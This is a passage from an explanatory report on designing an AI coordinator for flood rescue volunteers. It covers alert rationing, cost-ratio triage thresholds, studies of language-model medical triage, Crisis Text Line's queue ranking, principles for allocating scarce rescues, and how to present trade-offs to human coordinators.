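The error rate depended heavily on the dispatch code. Half the calls coded "not breathing at all" were cardiac arrests that crews treated, compared with 24% under the general code for cardiac arrest. Only two of the 90 calls about a partly blocked airway were arrests that crews treated. Removing that code from the alert criteria would have spared volunteers the other 88 alerts, but two patients would have lost their chance of early CPR. The data aren't enough to decide whether sparing volunteers those alerts would justify that loss.

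Physical injuries seem to be rare. *Risk of Physical Injury for Dispatched Citizen Responders* (Andelius, 2021) covers 9,574 Danish volunteers whom an app sent to 1,665 suspected cardiac arrests. Of the 7,334 who answered a question about injuries, 26 reported one, and the only severe injury was a broken ankle. People who were hurt might have been less likely to answer, so for one year the researchers also contacted those who hadn't. They reached 99% of them and found no injuries. This is reassuring about sending volunteers to a nearby address, but it is weak evidence about the risk of wading through a flooded street.

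The evidence on psychological harm is less direct. Delardes and colleagues cite several studies that found a very low risk, but they also identified 41 cases in which volunteers went to cardiac arrests without a medical cause, including hangings, overdoses and injuries. The Victorian rules exclude these cases, but distressed callers may not explain what happened, or the call-taker may learn of it too late. Volunteers who arrive after the paramedics may see the same things without being able to improve the patient's chances. Delardes and colleagues recommend limiting volunteers' exposure to such scenes and offering debriefing and psychological support. Untrained volunteers in a flood may need that support even more.

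### Rationing alerts

The average load on a volunteer can be very low. Denmark had 61,540 active cardiac arrest volunteers in August 2026 (*Ny rekord*, in the newspaper B.T., 2026), and about 85 people a day go to help (*Hjerteløbere er fremme på rekordtid men læge ser plads til forbedringer*, B.T., 2026). That is about one response per volunteer every two years. But some parts of the country are short of volunteers, and calls there presumably fall on the same few people.

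Food rescue platforms have studied repeated alerts more closely, because they need volunteers every day. They ask people to carry surplus food from businesses such as restaurants to organisations that serve poorer communities. A missed trip wastes food but rarely endangers anyone's life, so a platform can choose not to alert a willing volunteer today in order to keep that person for later. For *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement*, Tang, Raman and colleagues (2025) worked with 412 Food Rescue, which operates in more than 25 American cities.

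They use a model called a restless multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. Each volunteer is a machine, or "arm", and is either active or inactive. For each trip, the platform can alert at most B people, and it benefits only from alerting active ones. An alert can change a volunteer's state. The model is called "restless" because the state can also change without an alert.

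The platform should plan ahead when choosing whom to alert. Suppose it can send one alert a day, and one volunteer will lose interest after one more alert. That volunteer has a 0.6 chance of taking today's trip and a 0.9 chance of taking tomorrow's, which is closer to home. A second volunteer has a 0.5 chance on either day. A greedy rule, which picks whoever is most likely to accept that day, alerts the first volunteer today and the second tomorrow, for an average of 1.1 completed trips, while the reverse order averages 1.4.

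With many volunteers, comparing every possible order is impractical. Fifty volunteers with two states each have about a quadrillion joint states. The usual shortcut, the Whittle index, looks at each person separately by imagining a fee w for every alert:

Q(s, a) = −wa + r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here a is 1 if the platform alerts the volunteer and 0 if it doesn't, and Q is the total value of that choice. The other symbols mean the same as in the model for debris clearing, except that V now includes the fees for later alerts. An alert is worth sending only if the fee is low enough. The index is the fee at which the two choices are equally good. The platform calculates the index for every volunteer and alerts the B volunteers with the highest indices. Under certain conditions, this comes close to the best possible policy as the number of volunteers grows.

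An alert rule that works well overall can still work poorly in some neighbourhoods. Tang and colleagues report that an earlier alert algorithm achieved almost 90% completion in some areas, such as downtown, but 40% in some outer suburbs. The downtown region had 720 volunteers nearby, while the worst-placed region had 85, who were also further from the pick-up points. Tang and colleagues therefore give each region k its own budget of Bₖ alerts per trip. If fₖ is the share of trips that come from region k, the average Σ fₖBₖ must stay within the overall budget B.

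Separate budgets don't automatically favour the suburbs. Suppose there are equal numbers of downtown and suburban trips, and a volunteer accepts a downtown trip with probability 20% and a suburban one with probability 5%. With ten alerts per trip, the platform fills 89% of downtown trips and 40% of suburban ones. Moving five alerts from each downtown trip to a suburban one changes these rates to 67% and 54%, so fewer trips get a driver overall. With 20 alerts per trip, the same move lowers the downtown rate only from 99% to 96% and raises the suburban rate from 64% to 72%. A program that maximises the total number of filled trips would make the second move but not the first. Tang and colleagues therefore allow for a fairness rule that requires the average reward in every region to be at least a fraction θ of the overall average. Someone has to choose θ, and a higher value may mean fewer completed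 trips.

They tested the method on 50 simulated volunteers in three regions, with an average of five alerts per trip. Mitosis, their search program for setting the budgets, did better than random alerts, a greedy rule and the ordinary Whittle index. A more exhaustive search came close but took much longer. Mitosis also outperformed the simpler methods on real food rescue data. Its lead over one faster method shrank when most volunteers were steady or alerts were plentiful, so an organisation in that position may not need it.

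An AI coordinator in a flood would have trouble using such a model, because the model relies on data about how volunteers respond to repeated alerts, and the town's volunteers may never have received one. The model also counts fatigue only when it reduces the trips volunteers later make for the platform, so it would rate an exhausted volunteer who keeps saying yes as ideal.

### Duties to the people alerted

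Volunteers decide whether to take a risk for a stranger based on a short message, so the message should describe the risk. For the street near household B, it should give the depth of the water, the time of the last report, and whether the route is passable. It should also warn volunteers that the residents may already have left, or that they may find somebody dead. The Danish injury figures don't apply here because they come from a different task. The system shouldn't send an alert if nobody has assessed the danger, as the British guidance on assigning tasks also implies. If the water rises after a volunteer has accepted, the system should send the new information and ask whether they still accept.

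Consent also depends on being able to refuse without penalty. Victoria's volunteers have no legal duty to accept an alert, but software can still penalise refusal, for example by repeating the request until the person gives in or by showing refusal rates to a supervisor. The system should treat a lack of response as a refusal. If a crew refused because of a strong current, the system needs that information, but it can ask for the reason after the refusal has taken effect and let people skip the question.

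Predictions based on past refusals are harder to judge. Alerting people less often after they decline suits a volunteer who wants a rest, but it is unfair to one who turned down a single dangerous trip and still wants to help. Volunteers should be able to set their own availability and correct what the system has inferred.

Finally, the system should limit how often it alerts any one person. The budget B in the food rescue model only limits alerts per trip, so the same person can be at the top of the list every time. Some of the fairness rules that Tang and colleagues review guarantee each arm a minimum share of activations. That makes sense when being chosen is a benefit, but an alert at three in the morning is a burden, so volunteers need a maximum. The maximum should be a constraint, not a penalty that a great enough need can outweigh. After a distressing call, the system should stop alerting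 the volunteer until someone has spoken to them and they want to start again.

None of these studies establishes how many alerts are too many, so the organisation has to set its own limit, preferably after asking its volunteers. It should also ask them about exceptions. A volunteer who has reached the limit might well still want the call if someone's heart stops 200 metres away and no other volunteer is nearby. The app can ask about this at registration, before any emergency arises.

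## The value judgements inside a priority ranking

The matching formula gives each task a weight, wᵢ, but doesn't specify where the weight comes from. An AI coordinator will often set it by reading a message and assigning the request a priority. That priority combines an estimate of how likely it is that someone is in danger with a value judgement about how bad it would be to leave them there, compared with sending a boat unnecessarily. A crew that reaches the house can check the estimate, but what it finds there can't show whether the value judgement was right.

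### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose household B texts that water is "coming in a bit", and the AI coordinator puts the probability of an emergency at 20%. Let p be that probability, M the cost of missing a true emergency and U the cost of an unnecessary trip. Staying put has an expected cost of pM, and sending a boat has an expected cost of (1 − p)U. Sending is better when

pM > (1 − p)U

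The cost ratio, R = M/U, is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary response. Dividing both sides by U and rearranging gives

p > 1 / (1 + R)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the estimated probability of an emergency above which the coordinator should send help. It is 1/11, or about 9%, at a ratio of 10 to 1, and 50% at a ratio of 1 to 1. Household B's estimated probability is 20%, so it gets a boat at the first ratio but not at the second.

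The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the ratio of harms from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Volunteers who can't say how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary launch may find it easier to say how likely an emergency would have to be before they launched a boat.

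The ratio can also determine which of two programs is better. Suppose that 10 of 100 requests are emergencies. One program flags nine of them and raises 30 false alarms. The other flags six and raises five false alarms. The paper's measure, net benefit, is the number of emergencies found minus the number of false alarms divided by R. At 10 to 1, the first program scores 6 and the second 5.5. At 4 to 1, the first scores 1.5 and the second 4.75.

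Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe software in use at a mental health company that looks for signs of crisis in patients' chat messages and passes those messages to paid specialists. The team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review by hand to avoid missing one real crisis. After discussing the answers, they settled on 20 to 1, which gives a threshold of 0.048.

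The threshold in use was 0.01, which taken literally implies that missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm. The formula assumes calibrated probabilities, so about 20% of the cases rated at 20% should turn out to be emergencies. But this model was trained on messages of which 32% were crises, while in service the figure was about 0.6%. The team chose the threshold by searching for the lowest total penalty for errors in its data, which probably explains why it differs from the one the formula would give.

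In October 2022, the system caught 97.5% of the crises among 102,471 messages, and about a third of its flags were false alarms. The ratio of 20 to 1 applies to the most doubtful message that still gets flagged, not to the flags as a whole. The median wait for a specialist's review was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day, compared with an average of more than nine hours before.

### When another household is waiting

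An unnecessary trip by an idle boat uses fuel and some of the crew's energy, and puts them at some risk. If every boat is busy, the main harm is that somebody else loses help, which happens even if the first call was real.

Suppose a missed emergency counts as a loss of 100 points and a boat trip as a loss of 5. If only household B is waiting and its chance of an emergency is p, a trip there is worthwhile when 100p is more than 5, so the threshold is 5%. This treats missing an emergency as 19 times as bad as wasting a trip, because the first forgoes a net 95 points and the second loses 5. Now suppose there is only one boat and household A is also waiting, with a 30% chance of an equally serious emergency. Sending the boat to B uses up 5 points and gives up a trip to A worth 30 − 5 = 25. B's threshold rises to 30%, and the ratio falls to 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. With a 20% chance of an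 emergency, B would have got the boat when nobody else was waiting but now has to wait, even though a missed emergency still counts as a loss of 100 points.

The rise is smaller if the boat can do both trips. If going to B first reduces the expected benefit at A by only a fifth, or 6 points, B's threshold is 11%. To work this out, the AI coordinator needs to know how long each trip takes and how fast the danger is growing.

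Treating a missed emergency as ten times worse than an unnecessary trip is therefore right only for a particular queue. The organisation should decide how bad each underlying outcome is and let the software recalculate the threshold as requests arrive and boats return. It should also set a separate threshold for responses that use fewer resources. A phone call to B takes two minutes and no boat, so it is worth making at a probability far below 20%.

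If all emergencies are equally serious and all trips are equally burdensome, the request most likely to be an emergency goes first, whatever the ratio. The ratio only determines which requests are too doubtful to justify a trip.

### The ChatGPT Health study

Most language models now used for triage have no stated ratio, but they still have to trade one error against the other. The clearest evidence on how they do this comes from medicine, starting with a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service OpenAI launched in January 2026.

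Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 short descriptions of imaginary patients. They varied each one in 16 ways, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had already set the correct level, or two acceptable levels for borderline cases.

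The service under-triaged the emergency in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 responses came from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, the service under-triaged none. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases that patients could have monitored at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

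In borderline cases, comments from friends and relatives raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3% to 13%. Most of these shifts were towards less urgent care. A flood coordinator will receive many similar comments, such as a neighbour saying the old man next door always makes a fuss. The study found no significant effect of race or sex, but it was too small to rule out a difference that would matter.

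### Recovering priorities from choices

A high rate of under-triage could mean that a model fails to recognise emergencies, or that it recognises them but sets too high a threshold. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (July 2026), Yamin, Kelly and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University reused the vignettes to separate the two explanations. They tested six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, each at three levels of reasoning, for 18 configurations in all.

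For each case, they first asked the model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. They then looked for the probability threshold that best explained the answers, given the model's probabilities.

The same method would work on boats. Suppose an AI coordinator gives four requests probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30% and 60%, and recommends a boat only for the last two. Its threshold is between 15% and 30%, so its cost ratio is between about 2.3 and 5.7. Real choices are less consistent, and a model may refuse a boat at 32% but recommend one at 28%. Yamin and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic curve, in which the chance of a "yes" rises smoothly with the probability, and derived the ratio from that.

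The main comparison used 576 cases, of which 64 were clear emergencies, and left out the borderline ones. All the models were good at telling which patients were at higher risk. Their area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency, was between 0.95 and 0.99. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients. Models from the other families, with no stated priority, caught 94% to 100% and wrongly referred 12% to 28%.

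The researchers then told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, in plain language that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by about half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Much of the under-triage therefore seems to come from the threshold rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The threshold doesn't explain all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because the version in the original study is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its instructions.

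The team estimated the default ratios from a larger set of 1,248 cases. The ratios ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of avoiding missed emergencies, and differed between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. An organisation that upgrades its AI coordinator, or switches to a faster setting to save money, may therefore change who gets a boat without anyone deciding to.

Models also varied in how closely they followed a stated ratio. The team tested seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed them closely across most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, the responses of GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed with the ratio. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Giving the models the threshold instead of the ratio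 produced similar results.

A recovered ratio describes a model's choices relative to its own probabilities, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. If a model estimates a 5% chance that someone needs rescue when the true chance is 20%, and sends help only at 9% or above, its recovered ratio is a cautious 10 to 1, but it will still leave people stranded. Yamin and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Experts review a modest sample of local cases, the organisation states its ratio, and a program finds the cut-off on the model's probabilities that minimises total errors, weighted by that ratio. This works as long as the model ranks cases well and the relationship between its probabilities and real outcomes doesn't change. A flood unlike any in the sample could change it.

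Asking a model to state its own priorities is less reliable. An earlier paper by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), asked models to diagnose patients, with the option of deferring, and separately to state the cost ratios they would use. The general ratios a model stated predicted 24% to 58% of its decisions, depending on the model. Ratios inferred from its behaviour predicted 61% to 82%, though the comparison favours them because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions. Putting a probability in the prompt also made the models less inclined to defer. An AI coordinator might therefore refer fewer cases to a person because someone added a risk score to its input.

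### The limits of vignettes

The 52% figure from the ChatGPT Health study depends heavily on the form of the answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the original 60 vignettes. On the four emergency vignettes, under-triage was 17% with the original instructions. With the cases rewritten in a patient's words, it was 50% when the models could answer freely and 21% when they had to choose one letter.

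All the free-text "failures" advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Much of the advice was conditional, such as telling the patient to check their blood sugar and go to hospital if it was high. The original study treated the asthma case as clearly needing an emergency department, but the doctor who audited a sample of the answers disagreed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that their design can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored. According to Digital Health Insights, an OpenAI spokesperson made a related objection to the original study, saying that the service is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, not single prompts.

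This also matters for the recovered ratios, because the July experiment allowed only yes-or-no answers. An AI coordinator that sorts requests into four colours, or writes a sentence of advice for the human coordinator, may behave as though it had a different ratio. The organisation should test the AI in the answer format it will use.

A coordinator also cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to reveal its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 vignettes and found 23 cases of emergency under-triage. The chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 of those answers, and in 96% of all answers for which they gave a confidence rating. Models also still differ in accuracy. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems and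 found under-triage in 8% of high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1.

The vignettes differ most from a flood in that they have no queue. The model assesses each imaginary patient separately, so an unnecessary referral never takes a bed from anyone else. The experiments show that a stated ratio can change a model's threshold, but they don't test whether a model would raise its threshold correctly as the boats ran out.

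### Crisis Text Line

Trained volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American charity, counsel people in distress by text message. When more people write in than the volunteers can answer, software sets the order of the queue. The volunteers work from home, so allocation is simple and nearly everything depends on the ranking. In a 2019 interview with the Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton School, the charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, compared the queue to a hospital emergency room, where a heart attack is treated before a sprained ankle.

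Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) recounts how the ranking began. In 2013, staff drew up a list of 50 words, mostly by instinct, and any opening message that contained one went to the top of the ranking. The list flagged people who wrote that they were not suicidal, and missed people who described what they were about to do without using a listed word. The charity then trained a model on the opening messages of texters whom counsellors had rated high-risk in a survey after the conversation.

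Those labels record a volunteer's judgement, not what happened to the texter afterwards. They probably also under-represent people who gave up before a counsellor could assess them. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a later version that learned from conversations counsellors had tagged "Suicide", probably a broader group than people in immediate danger. Lublin also said that texters who mentioned being in the military were twice as likely to need a call to the emergency services as texters who wrote of wanting to kill themselves. This comparison is based on how often particular words preceded a call, which partly reflects when supervisors choose to make one.

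On more than 45,000 conversations, the 2017 model produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and reduced the miss rate by 13%. The follow-up post reported that the later version identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and that the charity could reach 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. By 2019, Lublin put the average wait for high-risk texters at under 38 seconds. The posts don't state how much worse a miss was considered than a false alarm, but the 2017 figures imply a choice about this. With a lower cut-off, the same model would have missed fewer people and raised more false alarms. Whether that would have been better depends on how long the false alarms would have kept others waiting.

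Defining the top category is also a value judgement. In 2017, imminent risk meant suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to the means and a timeframe of 24 hours or less. In the conversations that *Text Psychometrics* analyses, counsellors asked about a 48-hour timeframe. Widening the window puts more people at the front of the queue, where they compete with those who have less time.

Crisis Text Line still ranks its queue, and its *Privacy Policy*, updated in April 2026, states that it may use automated processes to order texters by urgency. An undated article in Interconnected describes AI moving messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or self-harm to the top, and reports that about a quarter of conversations involve suicidal thoughts. People do the counselling, and the service's *Code of Conduct* forbids volunteers to use outside AI tools in connection with texters' conversations.

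When so many people qualify as urgent, the order among them matters most, and a coarse ranking doesn't provide it. *FAIIR* (2024) reports on a youth mental health service that used Crisis Text Line's algorithm to sort conversations into high, medium and low risk. The algorithm rated 87% as medium, 13% as high and almost none as low. At those rates, if 30 people are waiting for two free volunteers, about 26 of them will have the same priority.

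### Principles for deciding who waits

In the arithmetic so far, every emergency has been equally serious. When they differ, someone has to decide what makes one claim stronger than another, and philosophers and doctors have proposed several principles for doing so.

Suppose one crew has dropped out and the remaining boat has time for only one trip. Household A, which called first, is a couple in their seventies. They will almost certainly die without the boat, and each has a 50% chance of surviving with it. Household B is a mother and two children on a roof that may hold. Each of them has a 50% chance of surviving without the boat and a 90% chance with it.

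Saving the most lives favours B, where the trip adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 expected survivors, compared with 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 at A. The best argument for this principle is that it counts everyone equally and gives the five people, taken together, the best odds. If none of them knew which house they would be in, they would all have reason to choose it. But it repeatedly passes over people who are hard to save, such as those in remote or badly flooded streets. The philosopher John Taurek raised a deeper objection in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He argued that no single person suffers the combined loss of several deaths, so more deaths are not a worse loss for anyone. He would have tossed a coin to decide whether to save one person or five. Most people find that hard to accept, especially as the larger number grows.

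If the aim is to save the most years of life, B is clearly the better choice. With ten years left for each of the couple, 45 for the mother and 75 for each child, the trip adds 78 expected years at B and 10 at A. Supporters argue that a child loses more by dying than someone who has already had a long life. But this aim puts old people last almost every time, along with people whose lives are likely to be shorter because of disability, illness or poverty. An AI coordinator would also have to guess ages and life expectancies from a text message.

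Under a rule of helping the worst off first, the boat goes to A. Emergency rooms use this rule, and it works well when the others can safely wait. If the boat could return before B's roof gave way, starting with A would also save the most lives. But with only one trip, the boat can end up going to people who are very unlikely to survive, while others who could have been saved die.

A lottery gives both households an equal chance. Nobody has to judge whose life is worth more, and nobody can get ahead through influence or a persuasive message. But a lottery also ignores everything the coordinator knows, which is hard to defend when one household is in far greater danger. It makes more sense for near ties, such as 1.2 against 1.0. If the couple's chance of surviving with the boat were 60% instead of 50%, the two trips would save the same number of lives, and few estimates made during a flood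 are precise enough to tell 50% from 60%.

First come, first served would send the boat to A because A called first. The rule is easy to understand and check, and the coordinator doesn't have to compare people. Among people with similar needs, it can work much like a lottery. But the order of calls depends on who has a charged phone, speaks the language and knows the number. Swaminathan and colleagues also point out that the rule can leave urgent messages waiting behind less urgent ones.

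In a 2009 *Lancet* article, Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel argued that no single principle is enough and that a fair system has to combine several. For the boats, a reasonable combination would be to help the worst off first while the others can wait, to save the most lives when they can't, and to draw lots when the estimates are too close to tell apart. Someone with the authority should choose the combination before the flood, because the software will apply one even if nobody chooses it. For example, a program that sets wᵢ to the number of people in each house is already close to following the principle of saving the most lives.

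### Disputes over pandemic triage scores

In 2020, hospitals expected to run out of ventilators, and many American states had plans for rationing them. Many of the plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the scores. Patients with lower totals were more likely to survive and would have had priority. Researchers had developed SOFA to describe how ill intensive care patients were, not to decide who should get treatment.

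Disability groups objected to some plans for excluding people outright. Alabama's plan described people with severe intellectual disabilities as unlikely candidates for a ventilator. The federal health department's civil rights office closed a complaint about it in April 2020, after the state withdrew the plan. In Britain, the health guidance body NICE advised doctors in March 2020 to assess adults using a frailty scale that scores people partly on how much help they need in daily life. Within days, after protests and the threat of a legal challenge, NICE clarified that doctors should not use the scale for younger people or people with stable long-term disabilities.

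SOFA can also disadvantage disabled people. One part uses speech and movement to measure brain function, so someone who could not speak before falling ill may seem closer to death than they are.

The dispute over race concerned another part of the score, creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, so their scores can be higher for reasons unrelated to the new illness. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues (2021) compared the scores with deaths in hospital and found that SOFA overestimated the risk for Black patients, and that leaving out creatinine reduced the error. Rationing by the full score would have mistakenly given some of these patients lower priority.

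Defenders of scoring reply that the alternative is a tired doctor's intuition, which may be more biased and leaves less of a record to check. They add that ignoring the chance of survival would cause more deaths in every group. These are good reasons to use a score, but they don't justify using one that is wrong about a particular group.

Better data can correct SOFA's errors about Black patients, because those are errors of estimation, but it can't resolve the dispute over plans that gave lower priority to people with conditions likely to shorten their lives after they left hospital. Even accurate predictions of how long patients will live can count against people whose lives are shorter because they have been poor or had worse medical care. Whether to consider life expectancy after discharge is a value judgement, and a more accurate model would only apply that judgement more consistently.

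A program that ranks flooded households to maximise rescues per hour will tend to put those with a wheelchair user last in every flood, because getting that person into a boat might take 20 minutes instead of five. The organisation could tell the program to use boarding time only to choose the crew and equipment, not to rank households. In a severe flood, that might mean fewer people rescued in total.

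## Showing trade-offs to human coordinators

A human coordinator with forty requests waiting can't consider every assignment, so the AI coordinator has to show them only the few that need a person's judgement. These are the choices where reasonable priorities lead to different plans. If one plan is better for every household, the AI can go ahead with it.

### A test for value conflicts

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) applies this standard definition to trade-offs between performance and fairness. Suppose one plan gives household A a 0.9 chance of rescue and household B a 0.3 chance, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The first plan dominates, so the program can drop the second without asking anyone.

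When neither plan dominates, the choice may still be easy. A plan that gives A 0.1 and B 0.31 is slightly better for B than the first plan, but hardly anyone would choose it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) makes the same point with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A program that flagged every such pair would overwhelm the coordinator with messages.

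Wang suggests a better test, building on work by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. The program scores the options under several sets of weights that all count as reasonable. The choice is hard if the top-scoring option differs between sets. An AI coordinator can apply this by recomputing its ranking under each priority the organisation accepts and flagging any reversal. Wang has not tried the test on a working system.

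The test also distinguishes hard choices from ties. If two identical crews are equally far from a house, every set of weights scores them equally, and the program can send either. A small advantage, such as being a minute closer, breaks a tie but usually doesn't resolve a value conflict, because the best choice still depends on which priority gets more weight.

### The flood an hour later

Suppose fog keeps both boats at the slipway for an hour while the river rises. Crew 1 is still stronger at both houses. Plan X sends crew 1 to A and crew 2 to B, and gives 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 expected rescues. Plan Y swaps the crews and gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

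Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use a formula that covers several priorities at once. If a and b are the two households' chances, a plan's score is

((aᵖ + bᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

The number p sets how much extra weight the worse-off household gets. At p = 1, the score is the ordinary average, which ranks plans by expected rescues. As p approaches 0, the score approaches √(ab), called Nash welfare, and doubling one household's chance makes up for halving the other's. As p falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the lower of the two chances.

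| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for household A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance for household B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average (p = 1) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Worse-off household only (p = −∞) | 0.30 | 0.50 |

X does better on the average and Y does better on the other two measures, so the program should flag the choice. The order reverses at a p of about 0.36, but few coordinators would know how to choose a value for p.

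Unequal weights can also reverse the ranking. Under Y, A gets 0.3 less than under X and B gets 0.2 more, so Y scores higher once B's weight is more than 1.5 times A's. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) describes measuring this sensitivity as the share of possible weightings that put each option first. If A's share of the total weight can be anything from 0 to 1, X comes first in 60% of the range. This 60% is not the probability that X is right, because the range includes weightings nobody would defend, such as ignoring B altogether. If A's share is limited to between 0.45 and 0.55, X always scores higher, and Y comes first only under the rules that favour the worse-off household.

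Before asking anyone about priorities, the program should check whether its estimates are accurate enough to show a conflict. If crew 1's true chance at A is below 0.8, Y is the best option under all three rules. A radio call to the crew might establish that, and then nobody would have to make a value judgement.

A large flood may have hundreds of possible plans, so the program also has to shorten the list. Kim and colleagues build a small portfolio of plans, chosen so that for every value of p at least one of them scores a set fraction of the best possible result. In their health care example, three plans were enough when the fraction was 60%. This helps shorten a long list, but it could hide the conflict in the flood example. Y scores at least about 92% as much as the better plan for every value of p, so with the fraction at 90% the portfolio could contain only Y, and the coordinator would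 not learn that A could have had a 0.9 chance. Once the list is down to two plans whose ranking reverses as p changes, the program should show both.

The message might read:

> A decision is needed by 15:10, in 4 minutes, and neither plan is best for both households. Plan X sends crew 1 to A and crew 2 to B, giving A a 90% chance of rescue and B 30%. Plan Y swaps the crews, giving A 60% and B 50%, which is 30 points lower for A and 20 points higher for B. X gives more expected rescues (1.2 against 1.1), while Y gives the worse-off household a better chance. The least certain figure is A's 90% under X, which could be as low as 75%. If it is below 80%, Y also gives more expected rescues. Both crews will take either trip. If you don't answer by 15:10, X goes ahead, as the organisation agreed in March.

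The line about uncertainty is probably more useful than a paragraph of argument. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on interface design, showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. Written explanations made little difference to how much they relied on it.

### A recommendation, reasons or a set of options

The message doesn't recommend a plan. Most decision software does, often with reasons attached, a design that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". In the alternative, which the computer scientist Tim Miller calls evaluative AI, the software gives evidence for and against each option and lets the person decide.

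A bare recommendation is quick to read, but people often follow it when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong, so a real system might mislead people less often.

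Evidence is mixed on whether giving reasons helps people spot an AI's mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it explained its predictions, largely because they accepted more of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy hardly changed.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 helped radiologists more than a list of possible diagnoses. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with different forms of help from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over no help. A list of five possible diagnoses, with the most likely first, raised it by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, doctors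 gave it as their answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for a wrong diagnosis that came with step-by-step reasoning.

Part of that gap reflects the quality of the advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, but the first item on its list was right in only 65%. One analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Another, limited to cases where GPT-4 did equally well or badly in every format, found no significant benefit. The list also had a clear favourite at the top and short justifications, so it was more like five ranked recommendations than a presentation of the evidence for and against each option.

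Experiments closer to evaluative AI found that it reduced over-reliance, though the drawbacks were not always the same. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), the average over-reliance score was 74 when people saw recommendations and 53 when they saw evidence for each hypothesis. People took no longer with the evidence, but they rejected somewhat more correct output.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a difference that accuracy alone would have missed. They asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was similar in every group, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying yes. The researchers measured this with

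c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

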